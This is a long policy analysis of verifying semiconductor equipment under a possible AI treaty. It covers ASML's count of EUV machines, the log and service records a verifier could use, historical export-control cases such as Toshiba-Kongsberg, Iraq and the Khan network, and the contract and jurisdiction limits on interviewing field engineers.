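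The count still depends on assumptions that an outsider can't easily test. A live connection shows that a machine is sending data, but not where it is. ASML knows the location because it delivered the machine there, its engineers keep working on it, and it believes nobody else could have moved it. ASML's argument that only it can move an EUV machine would be weaker if a customer had the necessary transport equipment, which may be why the American officials brought up such equipment. The 26 decommissioned machines have no connection to monitor, so a verifier would have to see either their remains or convincing records of their return and scrapping.

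ASML and the officials were also partly arguing about different things. A count of complete machines can't rule out shipments of components. Gilli and colleagues say an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, or roughly 700,000 counting the parts inside its subsystems, from about 5,000 suppliers. Some of the experts The Economist consulted thought parts might have reached China through those suppliers or other third parties. ASML's shipping records would not show such a sale. Its denial covers parts "specially designed" for EUV machines, so two people could agree on what a shipment contained and still disagree about whether the denial was true.

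Trust is also a problem, because ASML built the machines, monitors them, keeps the records and wrote the summary. An official who already suspects the company of bad faith has little reason to change his mind when it sends him more of its own figures. ASML had faced a different suspicion a few months earlier, when its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) denied that the company had ever offered to act on behalf of any government, or had knowingly broken an agreement with the Dutch, the Americans or anyone else. A toolmaker that regularly reported to a treaty verifier would probably have to answer both suspicions for as long as the treaty lasted.

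Good records can still be useful against a suspicious government. In this case, the officials may have had motives that no record could satisfy. Some Europeans told The Economist they feared Washington was trying to strong-arm ASML into moving more of its business to America. The company also cannot directly answer an accuser who keeps his evidence secret. A treaty could require a state that disputes a toolmaker's count to give the verifier, in confidence, at least a serial number, a shipment or a place to check.

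A verifier could also inspect the machines in person, which neither government has reported doing. To have a good chance of finding a single machine that is not where ASML thinks it is, the verifier would have to check nearly all 340. A random check of 34 has only a 10% chance of including that machine, and a 90% chance requires checking 306. The machines are concentrated in the fabs of a few large customers, though, so one trip would cover many of them.

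Visiting all 340 machines on the list would not reveal one that had been left off. To look for unlisted machines, the verifier could ask the suppliers of ASML's essential parts, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers, how much they have delivered. If Zeiss had delivered optics for many more machines than ASML says it has built, after allowing for spares and machines still in the factory, someone would have to explain the difference. This check relies on the honesty of two of ASML's closest partners rather than on ASML's own.

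### Older machines and other toolmakers

EUV is about the most favourable case for a verifier, because there is one maker and a few hundred machines, which are constantly serviced and permanently connected. DUV machines share some of these advantages. According to 凤凰网, Fouquet claims that ASML has had close to 100% of the Chinese lithography market for nearly 30 years. If so, ASML's delivery records would be a good starting list for most of the lithography machines in China, including the hundreds of DUV machines that The Economist mentions.

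Delivery records from decades ago are a poor guide to where machines are now, because owners can resell or move them without involving the toolmaker. The toolmaker may not hear of a second-hand machine until its new owner asks for a part or a software licence. If a fab never had an outside connection, there is also no loss of connection to detect.

The size of the fleet also makes honest mistakes much more troublesome. If 1% of the entries in the EUV list were wrong for innocent reasons, a verifier would have three or four machines to check. If 5% of the entries were wrong in a worldwide list of 5,000 older machines, there would be 250 to check, and a deliberately hidden machine would look like all the others. Both error rates and the 5,000 are invented, but the list of older machines would almost certainly be longer and less accurate than the EUV list. A verifier might do better to start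 with the newer DUV machines, which matter most for advanced chips and which the toolmaker still services often.

It would help if lithography machines could detect being moved. Several Japanese makers of computer-controlled machine tools already fit relocation sensors, which lock the tool after a move until the maker's staff release it. A treaty could require similar sensors on new lithography machines. Adding them to old machines would mean sending an engineer to each one, though the visits would at least produce an up-to-date list of those machines.

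American policy may cut off the supply of service records. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a draft bill, would have US agencies press allied governments to require licences for servicing machines at certain fabs, and to refuse those licences as a rule. The Economist reports that the bill would also restrict spare parts and software support. In August, TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) relayed a Dutch report that Washington was preparing to press the Netherlands for a near-total ban on ASML's sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A servicing ban might well slow the affected fabs, but it would also end the visit reports and parts orders that ASML uses to keep track of what is in them. A verifier who arrived a few years later would find that the records stopped on the day of the ban.

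Etching, deposition and measuring machines also keep detailed logs, often separately for each chamber, and their makers keep much the same service records as ASML. But these machines are more numerous, smaller and easier to move than lithography machines, and refurbished ones are widely traded, so a verifier could learn very little from one missing etching machine. The records would be more useful for comparing a fab's etching capacity with its lithography capacity.

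None of this covers machines that the host state's own companies build. Those companies depend on its government, and they would control the records and keep them in the host state. The gap is small in lithography for now, where Gilli and colleagues mention only five Chinese-built machines due for delivery in 2026. It is already much larger in etching and deposition.

### Checking the logs against other evidence

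Engineers are most useful here because they notice things that no sensor measures. Gilli and colleagues describe one who felt a barely perceptible warp in a cooling hose. If the hose had burst, the whole machine would have stopped. Gilli and colleagues also put the number of ASML's customer-support engineers at roughly 10,000, working in customers' fabs in twelve-hour shifts day and night. So for most of the EUV fleet, at least, somebody should be able to confirm or contradict what the log recorded in a given week.

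Engineers forget dates and mix up similar machines, while logs give precise times but no information about the building around the machine. A verifier should hear an engineer's account before showing them the log, because someone who has just read that a machine was idle in March will tend to remember it as idle. The verifier also has to know who wrote each record, because a visit report can't independently confirm the testimony of the engineer who filed it.

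Parts can give a third account of how hard a machine has worked. In a DUV machine the light comes from a pulsed laser, and the laser's discharge chamber wears out after a certain number of pulses. Suppose that one exposure pass over a wafer takes 30,000 pulses and that a chamber lasts for 40 billion. A chamber is then good for

40,000,000,000 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 1.3 million passes.

An owner who declares 650,000 passes a year should need a new chamber about every two years. If the supplier has been sending one every year, either the machine is doing twice the declared work or the extra chambers are going somewhere else. The engineer who fitted the chambers would know which. Both figures are round assumptions, and chambers sometimes fail early, so a verifier should look for a pattern across many machines before accusing anyone. Some machines use lasers from Gigaphoton, a Japanese competitor of ASML's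 subsidiary Cymer. For those machines, Gigaphoton could supply figures that ASML has had no chance to alter.

Customs declarations are useful because traders file them with governments for reasons unrelated to the treaty. They list the sender, recipient, weight and value of a shipment. If the exporting country recorded twelve lithography machines leaving for a state and that state declared ten, the verifier can ask about the other two. But customs officers don't track a machine after it clears the border, so their data won't show a later move from a warehouse to a fab. Traders can also conceal parts by describing them vaguely or shipping them through a third country.

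| Record | Who makes it | What it can help establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine log | Tool computer, under the fab owner's control | Running time, wafer counts, wear | The owner may filter, delete or replay it |
| Connection history | Toolmaker | When a machine went offline | An outage and a removal can look alike |
| Visit report | Field-service engineer | Serial number, site and date | It may repeat an old address, or an engineer may be bribed |
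| Parts record | Toolmaker or its supplier | Whether wear fits the declared use | Owners stockpile parts and swap them between machines |
| Licence record | Toolmaker | Upgrades and changes of owner | Owners may use unlicensed copies or do without |
| Customs declaration | Exporter or importer | Entry into the country | It says nothing about later moves |

The simplest way for an owner to deceive a verifier through the logs is to run the machine with its connection switched off and blame a network fault. Counters that only go up make this harder, because a laser whose count rose from 10 billion pulses before the gap to 11 billion after it must have run during the gap. The owner could reset the counter, and the reset alone would not prove deception, because technicians also reset counters when they replace a computer or a part. An engineer who was there could say whether anyone had made such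 a replacement.

Labels are easier to abuse. A fab could record the production of undeclared chips as engineering time, and nobody reading the log could detect this without knowing what was on the wafers. Wafer counts can also mislead, because one wafer going through a machine forty times can give the same total as forty wafers going through once each.

A more ambitious owner could send the toolmaker old data with new dates, or take the tool computer out of a machine and feed it simulated readings while the rest of the machine works elsewhere. This would be very hard to keep up with an EUV machine that ASML's engineers visit all the time, but it might be easy with an older machine that sends only a daily summary. Toolmakers could have each tool computer sign its log entries with a cryptographic key that the owner can't extract. A valid signature would show that the computer wrote the entry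 and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the computer was still connected to the machine.

A verifier who suspects this kind of fraud can have someone open the machine and compare its parts with the toolmaker's list for the machine's serial number. Many parts have their own serial numbers, and an engineer who has worked on the machine before would know where to find them.

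## Have equipment suppliers and their staff exposed hidden programmes before?

Comparing a machine with the toolmaker's parts list helps only if the toolmaker has been honest, and engineers can confirm the list only if they are willing to talk. Four cases from the 1980s to the 2000s, none involving chips, give some idea of how suppliers and their staff behave. In each, foreign companies had sold equipment or materials to a project that somebody wanted to hide, and in two, the suppliers' staff had worked on site.

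### The milling machines in Leningrad

In 1979 a Soviet trade organisation asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow, to find milling machines for making ship propellers. CoCom, an informal body through which Western countries and Japan agreed what to withhold from communist states, allowed only controls that could steer two axes at once. The Soviet buyers wanted nine, which would let them cut smoother and therefore quieter propellers. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988) reports that Toshiba Machine built them four machines, each two storeys high, for about $17 million, and that Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computerised controls. Both companies falsely told their governments that the equipment was within the two-axis limit.

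*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that the sale included five years of maintenance and spare parts, and that Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips in eighteen months to install the machines. They worked in a Leningrad shipyard, although the export papers named a civilian electricity project. Wicken thinks the technicians who did the work must have known the machines' controls broke the rules. As far as is publicly known, none of them told the authorities.

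Kazuo Kumagai, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, exposed Toshiba Machine's sale of machines to the Soviet Union. After his company dismissed him, he allegedly threatened to reveal the sale unless Toshiba paid him. When it didn't, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985, two years after the first two machines were in place. He had been involved in the sale himself. *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (Tokyo District Court, 1988) names him as the person through whom the conspirators sent software for the machines to Moscow in July 1984.

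The letter may not have been the only lead. Wrubel reports that Pentagon officials credited a series of clues instead, and King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) suggests that the sale may have been discovered by more than one route. The American evidence did not persuade Japan quickly. According to the chronology in *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA officer who worked on the affair, Washington raised the sale with Tokyo in the first half of 1986, and Tokyo denied it. A senior Pentagon official tried again in December with better intelligence, but Tokyo used information from Toshiba to reject the complaint. The Americans then announced their evidence at a CoCom meeting in January 1987. Norway soon began a serious investigation, but Japan admitted the violation only between May and July, after press reports had stirred up Congress.

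The Tokyo District Court found that after Kumagai's disclosure everyone involved in the sale had agreed to destroy documents and send the trade ministry a false report. The Japanese government relied on Toshiba and so passed a lie on to an ally. This is not evidence against ASML's count of EUV machines, but if a treaty relies on toolmakers' records, it is a good reason for a verifier to ask for the records themselves rather than a summary by the company or its government.

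The affair began with four machines, but surviving records led Norwegian police to many more sales. The police examined 141 control units that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, and concluded that selling 112 of them had broken CoCom's rules. Wicken thinks only 17 gave the Soviet Union technology it could not otherwise have had, since most of the rest were of a kind that Western governments usually licensed or had not yet clearly banned.

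In Japan, the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had already passed, so the Tokyo court could convict Toshiba Machine and two of its staff only for later supplying twelve cutter heads and some software. They had sent these in the summer of 1984 because Soviet engineers had inspected the machines and complained. Without this after-sales service, there might have been no conviction. A case over a chipmaking machine could also depend on after-sales service, since the toolmaker keeps supplying parts and software for years after the sale.

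### The German engineers who helped Iraq

In the late 1980s Iraq was secretly trying to build gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Its most important foreign helpers were Bruno Stemmler, Walter Busse and Karl Heinz Schaab, who had all worked on centrifuges at MAN, a German engineering company. H+H Metalform, a German machine maker half-owned by Iraq, arranged their trips to Baghdad. The three men were accomplices who sold secret designs, but some of their work in Iraq was ordinary service work.

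In August 1988 Iraqi officials took Stemmler to Rashdiya, their main centrifuge research site, to fix a vacuum problem in a test stand, which he did fairly easily. He had been inside the building that inspectors would later most want to find, but his drivers had taken a roundabout route. When journalists and the German authorities asked him in 1990 where it was, he placed it in southeastern Baghdad, although Rashdiya is north of the city. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology, Part I*, a history by the Institute for Science and International Security on exportcontrols.info, gives his mistake as the reason nobody discovered the site until after the 1991 Gulf War.

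Stemmler's description of the interior might have been more useful than his guess at the address. The test stands were in pits about 6.5 metres deep, with concrete walls 40 centimetres thick in case a centrifuge broke loose. An inspector who knew that could have looked for the pits. But after the war Iraq dismantled them and scattered miscellaneous equipment around the building to disguise it, so the description would have gone out of date too.

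Other suppliers had less chance to understand what they were working on. Iraq hired the German firm Interatom to construct a building for assembling and testing centrifuges, but told it the building was a workshop for tubes and kept the centrifuge specialists away from the firm. Interatom recommended a concrete floor 80 centimetres deep throughout, but the Iraqis insisted on a different floor in one room, where they wanted pits for centrifuges. An alert builder might have wondered why a tube workshop needed pits. Iraq gave drawings of individual components for its first centrifuges to four different companies, according to exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*.

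Of these cases, a visit to Brazil comes closest to a toolmaker finding an undeclared use of its own machine. In 1987 Dietrich Hinze, a co-owner of H+H, went to a Brazilian naval facility that had bought one of his machines to make rocket parts. He saw the staff using it to try to make centrifuge rotors and, by his own account, told them that the machine was not meant for this. Afterwards, his concern was losing business. A competitor was paying Busse to persuade the Brazilians to replace the machine, so Hinze offered Busse 300,000 marks, twice as much, to talk them out of it. When Hinze returned two or three years after his first visit, the Brazilians let him into only the room where the machine stood.

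The warning about Iraq probably came from MAN's offices in Germany. By September 1988, some MAN employees knew that Stemmler and Busse were helping an Arab country with centrifuges. When Stemmler asked one of them for documents and parts, the man refused, tried to talk him out of the plan, and then proposed that they both forget the meeting. According to Schaab, MAN alerted the authorities after Stemmler had approached one of its employees. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology, Part II*, from exportcontrols.info, can't confirm who alerted them, but describes it as inevitable that one of the many people Stemmler approached would.

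In July 1989 German police took Stemmler, Busse and Hinze from their homes and questioned them all day. All three had helped Iraq's centrifuge programme, which was still running. Hinze recalls that the police mainly wanted to know whether the men had filed their export applications properly. The police released them without charge, and the business with Iraq continued. The following April, Iraqi officials drove Schaab on three evenings to a building that was probably Rashdiya, where he assembled a test machine his company had shipped in pieces. An interviewer who understood centrifuges might have learned more from the three men in 1989, though they would also have had more reason to lie.

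After the Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had to work largely from the equipment it found in Iraq. In December 1991 it published the names of 13 manufacturers, most of them German (Los Angeles Times, *13 Firms Named in Probe of Iraq's Nuclear Program*, 1991). The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, cautioned that his inspectors had only identified equipment. A speaker in a video series from PNNL, an American government laboratory, recalls that the decision to publish the names was very controversial but thinks it helped win states' cooperation.

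When German investigators raided Schaab's company in the early 1990s, they found misleading trip reports that he had written to hide his centrifuge work. A court convicted him in 1993 of illegally exporting rotors, a minor offence at the time. The rest of his work came to light through Iraq. Hussein Kamel, the minister in charge of Iraq's programme, defected in August 1995, and Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, exportcontrols.info reports. The IAEA learned that year of a machine for winding carbon-fibre rotors, which Schaab had helped to design, and traced it to a warehouse in Jordan.

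Schaab eventually talked, but by then UN inspectors had left Iraq, and Stemmler and Busse were dead. He fled to Brazil, came back, and pleaded guilty in 1999 to treason for selling centrifuge documents, hoping to avoid more time in prison. His confession helped the prosecutors reconstruct what he had done, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology, Part III*.

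### The growth media Iraq couldn't explain

UN inspectors used sales records to overcome Iraq's denial about biological weapons, without needing testimony from any supplier's employee. The records were for growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals and clinics also use growth media, so a purchase is suspicious only if it is far larger than they could need.

Iraq at first denied having had an offensive biological programme. In the autumn of 1994 UNSCOM, the UN commission set up to disarm Iraq, tried to account for the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired, according to a UN report reproduced by FAS. This strengthened its suspicion that a factory called Al Hakam made biological agents. In December it asked a few governments what they knew about sales to Iraq. Israel provided copies of documents showing that Oxoid, a British company, had sold Iraq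 ten tons of growth media in the 1980s, according to the news agency JTA's summary of a New York Times investigation.

Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of bacterial growth medium before 1991, and UN monitors found 22 tonnes unused at several sites, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. That left 20 tonnes unexplained. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) puts the amount in question at 17 tonnes, possibly because some of the 20 had an innocent use. On 1 July 1995 Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, announced that Iraq had told him about its biological arsenal and where the 17 tonnes had gone.

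Iraq gave way a month before Kamel defected, so his defection was not the cause. The sales records weren't enough by themselves, because Oxoid had sold an ordinary product and its invoices became incriminating only after monitors had counted how much was left. The British Iraq Inquiry records that UNSCOM had also held interviews and carried out inspections before it concluded that Iraq's declarations were "fundamentally wrong".

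The missing growth media forced some admission from Iraq but did not give the inspectors a full account. In 1999 UNSCOM still could not present a material balance for the biological programme. It was also still waiting for answers from several governments that it needed to check Iraq's foreign purchases for all its banned weapons (UN, 1999). Checking a fab's declared output against its orders for laser chambers works the same way, and inspectors might also have to wait for answers from the suppliers' governments.

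### Khan's suppliers, and a witness out of reach

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, ran a black market that supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and others. Few of the people who made the parts can have known where the parts were going. A centrifuge has about a hundred different components, and Libya ordered roughly a million parts in total, according to a report by the Institute for Science and International Security in Dawn. Workshops in several countries each made particular parts and sent them under false end-user certificates to Dubai, where they were repackaged for Libya.

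Some suppliers knew a great deal, and at least one family reportedly informed on Khan's network. According to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, the CIA recruited the Tinners, Swiss suppliers whose dealings with Khan began in the 1970s. If so, they are the clearest example in these four cases of suppliers exposing a programme while it was still running. But they were accomplices working for an intelligence service, an arrangement a treaty body could not easily copy.

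When the network came to light, investigators wanted to question Khan because he could tell them who else had bought from him. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him and refused to let the IAEA or the United States interview him, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. Malaysia also blocked access to Khan's confidant, the Dubai businessman Buhary Syed Abu Tahir. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the BBC, "We have not been allowed by Pakistan to talk to the man," according to Dawn's *IAEA denied access to A.Q. Khan* (2004). Musharraf also refused to hand over documents but offered to discuss the results of Pakistan's own investigation, Dawn reported. Pakistan later declared the case closed. Mishra (2006) criticises that decision in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* for leaving many questions unanswered.

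Pakistani officials questioned Khan and his aides and passed on part of what they heard to the IAEA. Experts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan's disturbing nuclear trail* found the documents from raids on companies in Germany, Switzerland, Turkey, Malaysia, Dubai and South Africa far more useful. But those documents could not establish who all the customers were. An IAEA report described by Dawn found that the network had passed on much of its material electronically, so any number of buyers might have had copies.

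A witness's home state may obstruct interviews, although plans to interview toolmakers' engineers tend to assume that it will help and that the host state will obstruct. Pakistan was the home state in this case, and it protected the main witness amid speculation that senior military officers had known what he was doing. The Netherlands or Japan would probably have less to hide about an ordinary service engineer, but either might hesitate if an interview could embarrass its licensing officials or expose the trade secrets of one of its most important companies.

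### Were records or people more useful?

Records did more to prove these cases, and people were more useful for starting them.

| Case | What opened it | Did suppliers or staff speak freely? | What supplied the proof | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba and Kongsberg | A letter from a dismissed employee, perhaps with other clues | Yes, after an alleged demand for money | Company files, police work and US intelligence | Two years from first installation to letter, then a year and a half to Japan's admission |
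| Iraq's centrifuges | Probably a warning from MAN, which led nowhere; later, inspections | Mostly not; the main confession came in court | Equipment on site and Iraq's own documents | Seven years from Stemmler's repair to the full picture |
| Iraq's growth media | UNSCOM's attempt at a material balance | No supplier testified | Sales records and a count of what was left | At least five years from the sales |
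| Khan network | Libya's disclosures and, reportedly, CIA informants | The Tinners reportedly informed for the CIA; Pakistan kept Khan from investigators | Papers from company raids | Years, though the CIA may have known sooner |

Records were often false as well. Toshiba and Kongsberg lied on their export applications, Khan's suppliers used false certificates, and Schaab faked his trip reports. The useful records were mostly ones that companies had kept to run their business, without inspectors in mind, such as Oxoid's sales papers and Kongsberg's records of control-unit sales. Toolmakers now keep service records for the same reason, but that might change if a treaty made those records evidence. A company with something to hide would then have a reason to falsify them, as Schaab did with his trip reports.

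These delays suggest that engineers may not give early warning. If a letter like Kumagai's came two years after the machines arrived in a hidden fab, and the supplier's home government then denied its claims for another year and a half, the fab would have been making chips for most of those three and a half years.

No ordinary service engineer is known to have come forward in any of the four cases. Kumagai worked for the trading company that had arranged the sale, and the Tinners and the German centrifuge experts were suppliers who profited from what they sold. The closest example is the unnamed person at MAN who may have warned the authorities, but who worked in Germany and had probably never been to Iraq. Engineers may have helped in ways that intelligence services keep secret, and the clues that Pentagon officials mentioned could have included some from engineers. But UNMOVIC (2005), the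 UN body that took over from UNSCOM, counted more than 200 foreign suppliers to Iraq between the mid-1970s and 1990. If their staff had often spoken up, the inspectors who arrived in 1991 would have known much more than they did.

The numbers from the Leningrad shipyard can be set against the reporting rates assumed earlier for a hidden fab. Suppose that 20 technicians from the two companies had seen the machines, and that each had a 5% chance per year of reporting them. Over the two years before Kumagai's letter, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be

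0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%.

At the highest rate in Grimes's study of exposed secrets, it would be 99%. The technicians' silence therefore fits the lower rate better, though the figure of 20 is a guess and one shipyard is too little evidence to decide between the rates.

Money and fear explain some of the silence. Kongsberg's computer division was losing money and faced closure when it took the order, so a technician who reported the order might have put his colleagues out of work. Schaab writes in exportcontrols.info's *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s* that he saw a chance to give his employees better-paid, more skilled work. Some German suppliers told exportcontrols.info that in the 1990s they were afraid to reveal what they had done in case Iraq retaliated.

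Many insiders also didn't think the rules deserved their loyalty. Wicken writes that Norwegian engineers widely saw CoCom's list as an American weapon in a trade war. Kongsberg's sales manager, Bernhard John Green, told the press in 1987 that he didn't really understand the fuss. An ASML engineer who thinks Washington restricts chip tools to help American companies might feel the same about an AI treaty if it looked like a continuation of those controls. The engineer would have more reason to feel bound by a treaty that his or her own country had negotiated and that also applied to the United States.

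These cases are a poor test of interviews, because hardly anyone interviewed the people who had done the work. The engineers who came home from Leningrad could keep the secret by saying nothing. CoCom had a permanent staff of about a dozen, according to Wrubel, and left enforcement to its members.

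## Do contracts and home-state law let engineers talk, and could they be compelled?

Even a willing engineer may not be free to tell a verifier about a customer's fab. Toolmakers promise their customers confidentiality, and engineers often sign confidentiality agreements themselves. A law in the engineer's home state can override these commitments or compel the engineer to answer questions, but legislators wrote the existing laws for courts, ministries and police, not international inspectors.

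### What toolmakers promise a fab's owner

Toolmakers rarely publish their contracts with advanced fabs, but some post standard terms on their websites, and a few agreements appear in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of these documents are American, and a large Chinese fab may well have negotiated different terms.

One of the most detailed examples is ASML's *Price Quotation* (2019) to Akoustis, a small chipmaker in New York State, for a refurbished lithography machine. As a condition of the warranty, Akoustis must give ASML's service staff "prompt, full and free access" to the machine and the premises. Akoustis may require them to sign non-disclosure agreements first, and must have one of its own employees on the premises while they work. It also lets ASML automatically collect data from the machine, including process settings and connections to other equipment,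 for as long as Akoustis owns or operates it.

ASML may therefore collect much of what a verifier would want to see. But the contract treats the data as Akoustis's confidential information. It lists what ASML may do with the data, such as repairing the machine, tuning it and developing new features, and the list does not include reporting to a treaty body.

Applied Materials' *Semiconductor Equipment, Parts and Service Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) are a little looser. Applied may disclose customers' data for benchmarking and product development, as long as no third party can tell which customer the data came from. A worldwide total might meet that condition, but a list of fabs would not. Joseph Farah, writing for Applied, says that customers who buy remote support authorise named experts at the start of the agreement, so a verifier who could read such an agreement would at least learn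 whom to interview.

The contracts differ most over what an engineer sees. KLA's *General Terms* (2019) protect visual information if the recipient should reasonably have understood that it was confidential, which would obviously cover a hidden production line. Applied's terms require the customer to identify visual information as confidential when showing it, and to confirm this in writing within 30 days. Read literally, that clause would protect a hidden line only if the owner wrote to Applied about it. The owner has an easier argument, however, because the same terms make the sales contract and the activities under it confidential, which probably includes the fact that an engineer visited.

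Intel's purchase agreement with Delta Design, which makes chip-testing equipment, forbids Delta's staff to use proprietary information they "happened upon" during their work (Intel, 2007). Intel may also ask each employee to sign a separate access agreement. Applied Materials' terms reject any site-access papers not attached to the quotation, but an engineer who signs one at the gate may still be personally bound by it.

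Breaking these promises could be expensive. ASML limits each side's liability to the price of the goods or services in dispute, and KLA limits it to the fees paid or a million dollars, whichever is less, but neither limit applies to breaches of confidentiality. A toolmaker's lawyers would therefore have good reason to tell engineers not to speak to a verifier unless a law required it.

### Disclosures that the law requires

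Applied's terms permit disclosure when "Law" requires it or when "a tribunal with jurisdiction" orders it. A home-state court order would qualify, as would a demand from a ministry with the statutory power to make one. A request from an international inspector probably would not, because an inspector is not a tribunal and the law does not require disclosure if the company may lawfully refuse.

The treaty itself might not supply the missing requirement, because treaties bind states. American courts will often not enforce a treaty against a private company until Congress has passed a law to carry it out. The Dutch constitution, by contrast, gives direct effect to treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone, so a precisely worded duty to report might bind ASML without a further statute, though Dutch legislators would still have to set the penalties.

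Applied defines "Law" unusually broadly, to include international laws and orders from "all governmental units, agencies, and entities". Its lawyers could argue that a treaty body is a governmental entity, and the fab owner's lawyers could reply that it doesn't govern anyone. The answer might also depend on which Applied company did the work, because Chinese law governs parts and service contracts with two of its Chinese subsidiaries. Disputes under those contracts go to arbitrators in San Francisco, who might have to decide whether an American order counts as "Law" in a contract governed by Chinese law.

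Other toolmakers' contracts permit less disclosure. KLA's confidentiality clause has no exception for disclosures required by law. The terms of Mattson (2026), a smaller American toolmaker, bar disclosure of the other side's confidential information to any third party. ASML's contract with Akoustis and Intel's with Delta Design have exceptions, but only for the terms of the agreements. Separate non-disclosure agreements cover everything else.

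A home-state court would almost certainly enforce its own order despite the missing exception, and KLA's terms require both sides to obey applicable law. The omission matters more if the customer can sue elsewhere. ASML's standard terms reduce that risk by sending disputes about machines used outside the United States to a court in Rotterdam under Dutch law, though a host state's courts might still hear a case.

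Exceptions usually come with a duty to warn the customer. Applied must notify the customer as soon as reasonably possible, give it a chance to contest the disclosure and cooperate if it does. Intel and Delta Design must give each other ten business days' notice before disclosing their agreement. If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty gives only 24 hours' notice of a challenge inspection. Two weeks' notice of an interview would give a dishonest owner plenty of time to coach witnesses or brick up a doorway, so a law implementing the treaty would have to suspend the duty to warn.

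### Whom can a home state reach?

Suppose three engineers work on the same ASML machine in a Chinese fab. One is a Dutch national on a six-month assignment, another is a Chinese national who works for ASML's Chinese subsidiary, and the third is a Malaysian freelancer. The Netherlands can claim authority to make rules for people on its territory, for its own nationals anywhere, and for ASML as a Dutch company. Enforcing those rules abroad is harder, because international courts have held since the *Lotus* judgment of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A Dutch official would therefore need China's permission to question any of the three there.

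Dutch engineers are the easiest to bind, because they will probably return to a home, a bank account and an employer in the Netherlands. Dutch administrative law already obliges people to cooperate with officials who supervise compliance with a statute, so parliament could appoint such officials for an AI treaty. Punishing an engineer for keeping quiet while abroad would be harder. The Dutch criminal code generally covers a citizen's acts abroad only if they are also crimes in the country where they happen, and failing to report a Chinese fab to the Netherlands is not a crime in China. Parliament could write an exception, or it could require engineers to file a report at an office in the Netherlands, so that the failure to file would arguably happen there.

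American courts have gone further. In the 1920s, a court in Washington wanted Harry Blackmer, an oil executive living in Paris, as a witness in a corruption trial. He ignored subpoenas served by an American consul. The court fined him $60,000, to be taken from his property in the United States, and the Supreme Court upheld the fines in 1932 because a citizen abroad still owes his country a duty to testify. The law behind that decision remains in force and covers residents as well as citizens. But Blackmer stayed in France, which shows that a court can use a witness's nationality and property at home to punish silence and still not get the testimony.

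The Netherlands has much less power over the Chinese engineer. It can order ASML to hand over records held in the Netherlands, including any visit reports the engineer has filed, and to instruct its subsidiary to cooperate. It has no direct authority over the subsidiary or its staff.

A Dutch court once upheld this distinction against the United States. In 1982 the United States forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texan company, held back an order of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground. A court in The Hague ordered it to deliver them because American ownership did not make Sensor an American company. A Chinese court could use the same reasoning against a Dutch order to ASML's Chinese subsidiary.

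If the Chinese engineer came to the Netherlands for training, Dutch law would apply during the visit. Questioning visiting trainees might work once, but China could then stop its nationals from going, and ASML would have good reason to hold the training elsewhere.

ASML's *General terms and conditions* require suppliers who work at a customer's site to follow the local house rules, so a freelance engineer may owe secrecy to the fab without being on ASML's staff. The Netherlands could order ASML to put a duty to attend interviews in every freelancer's contract. ASML could then stop hiring someone who refused, but only Malaysia could impose a fine or a prison sentence, and only if it had joined the treaty and passed its own law.

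### The American rule of October 2022

The best evidence that a home state can reach individual engineers is *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 7 October 2022. The rule mostly restricted chips and machines, but one part restricted people. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) notes that this part took effect on 12 October, so engineers and their employers had five days to prepare.

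The rule required "U.S. persons" to have a licence before they shipped certain items to advanced fabs in China, helped others to ship them, or serviced them there. ArentFox Schiff's *Prohibited US Person Activities* (2022) sets out which fabs counted as advanced:

- those making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors;
- those making NAND flash memory, the kind used for storage, with 128 layers or more;
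- those making DRAM, the working memory of computers, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less.

US persons include American citizens, permanent residents, people with certain protected statuses, such as refugees, American companies with their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American living in Eindhoven and working for ASML was therefore covered. The rule relied on Washington's authority over the person repairing the machine, so it applied to items that were not subject to ordinary American export controls, which could include a European machine with little American content.

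The legal basis was an older rule against helping foreign weapons programmes. BIS told US persons that supporting an advanced Chinese fab "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, so they needed a licence. A government that wanted engineers to give interviews might be able to interpret an existing law just as broadly, but a court would probably scrutinise a duty to speak more closely than a ban on repairs.

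Companies complied before they were sure what the rule meant. Press reports from that week say ASML told its American staff, and foreign nationals on its staff living in the United States, not to service, ship to or support any customer in China, directly or indirectly, until it had worked out which fabs were affected. KLA told staff to stop supplying and servicing advanced fabs in China. Lam and KLA also suspended support for machines at YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, and withdrew the staff stationed there.

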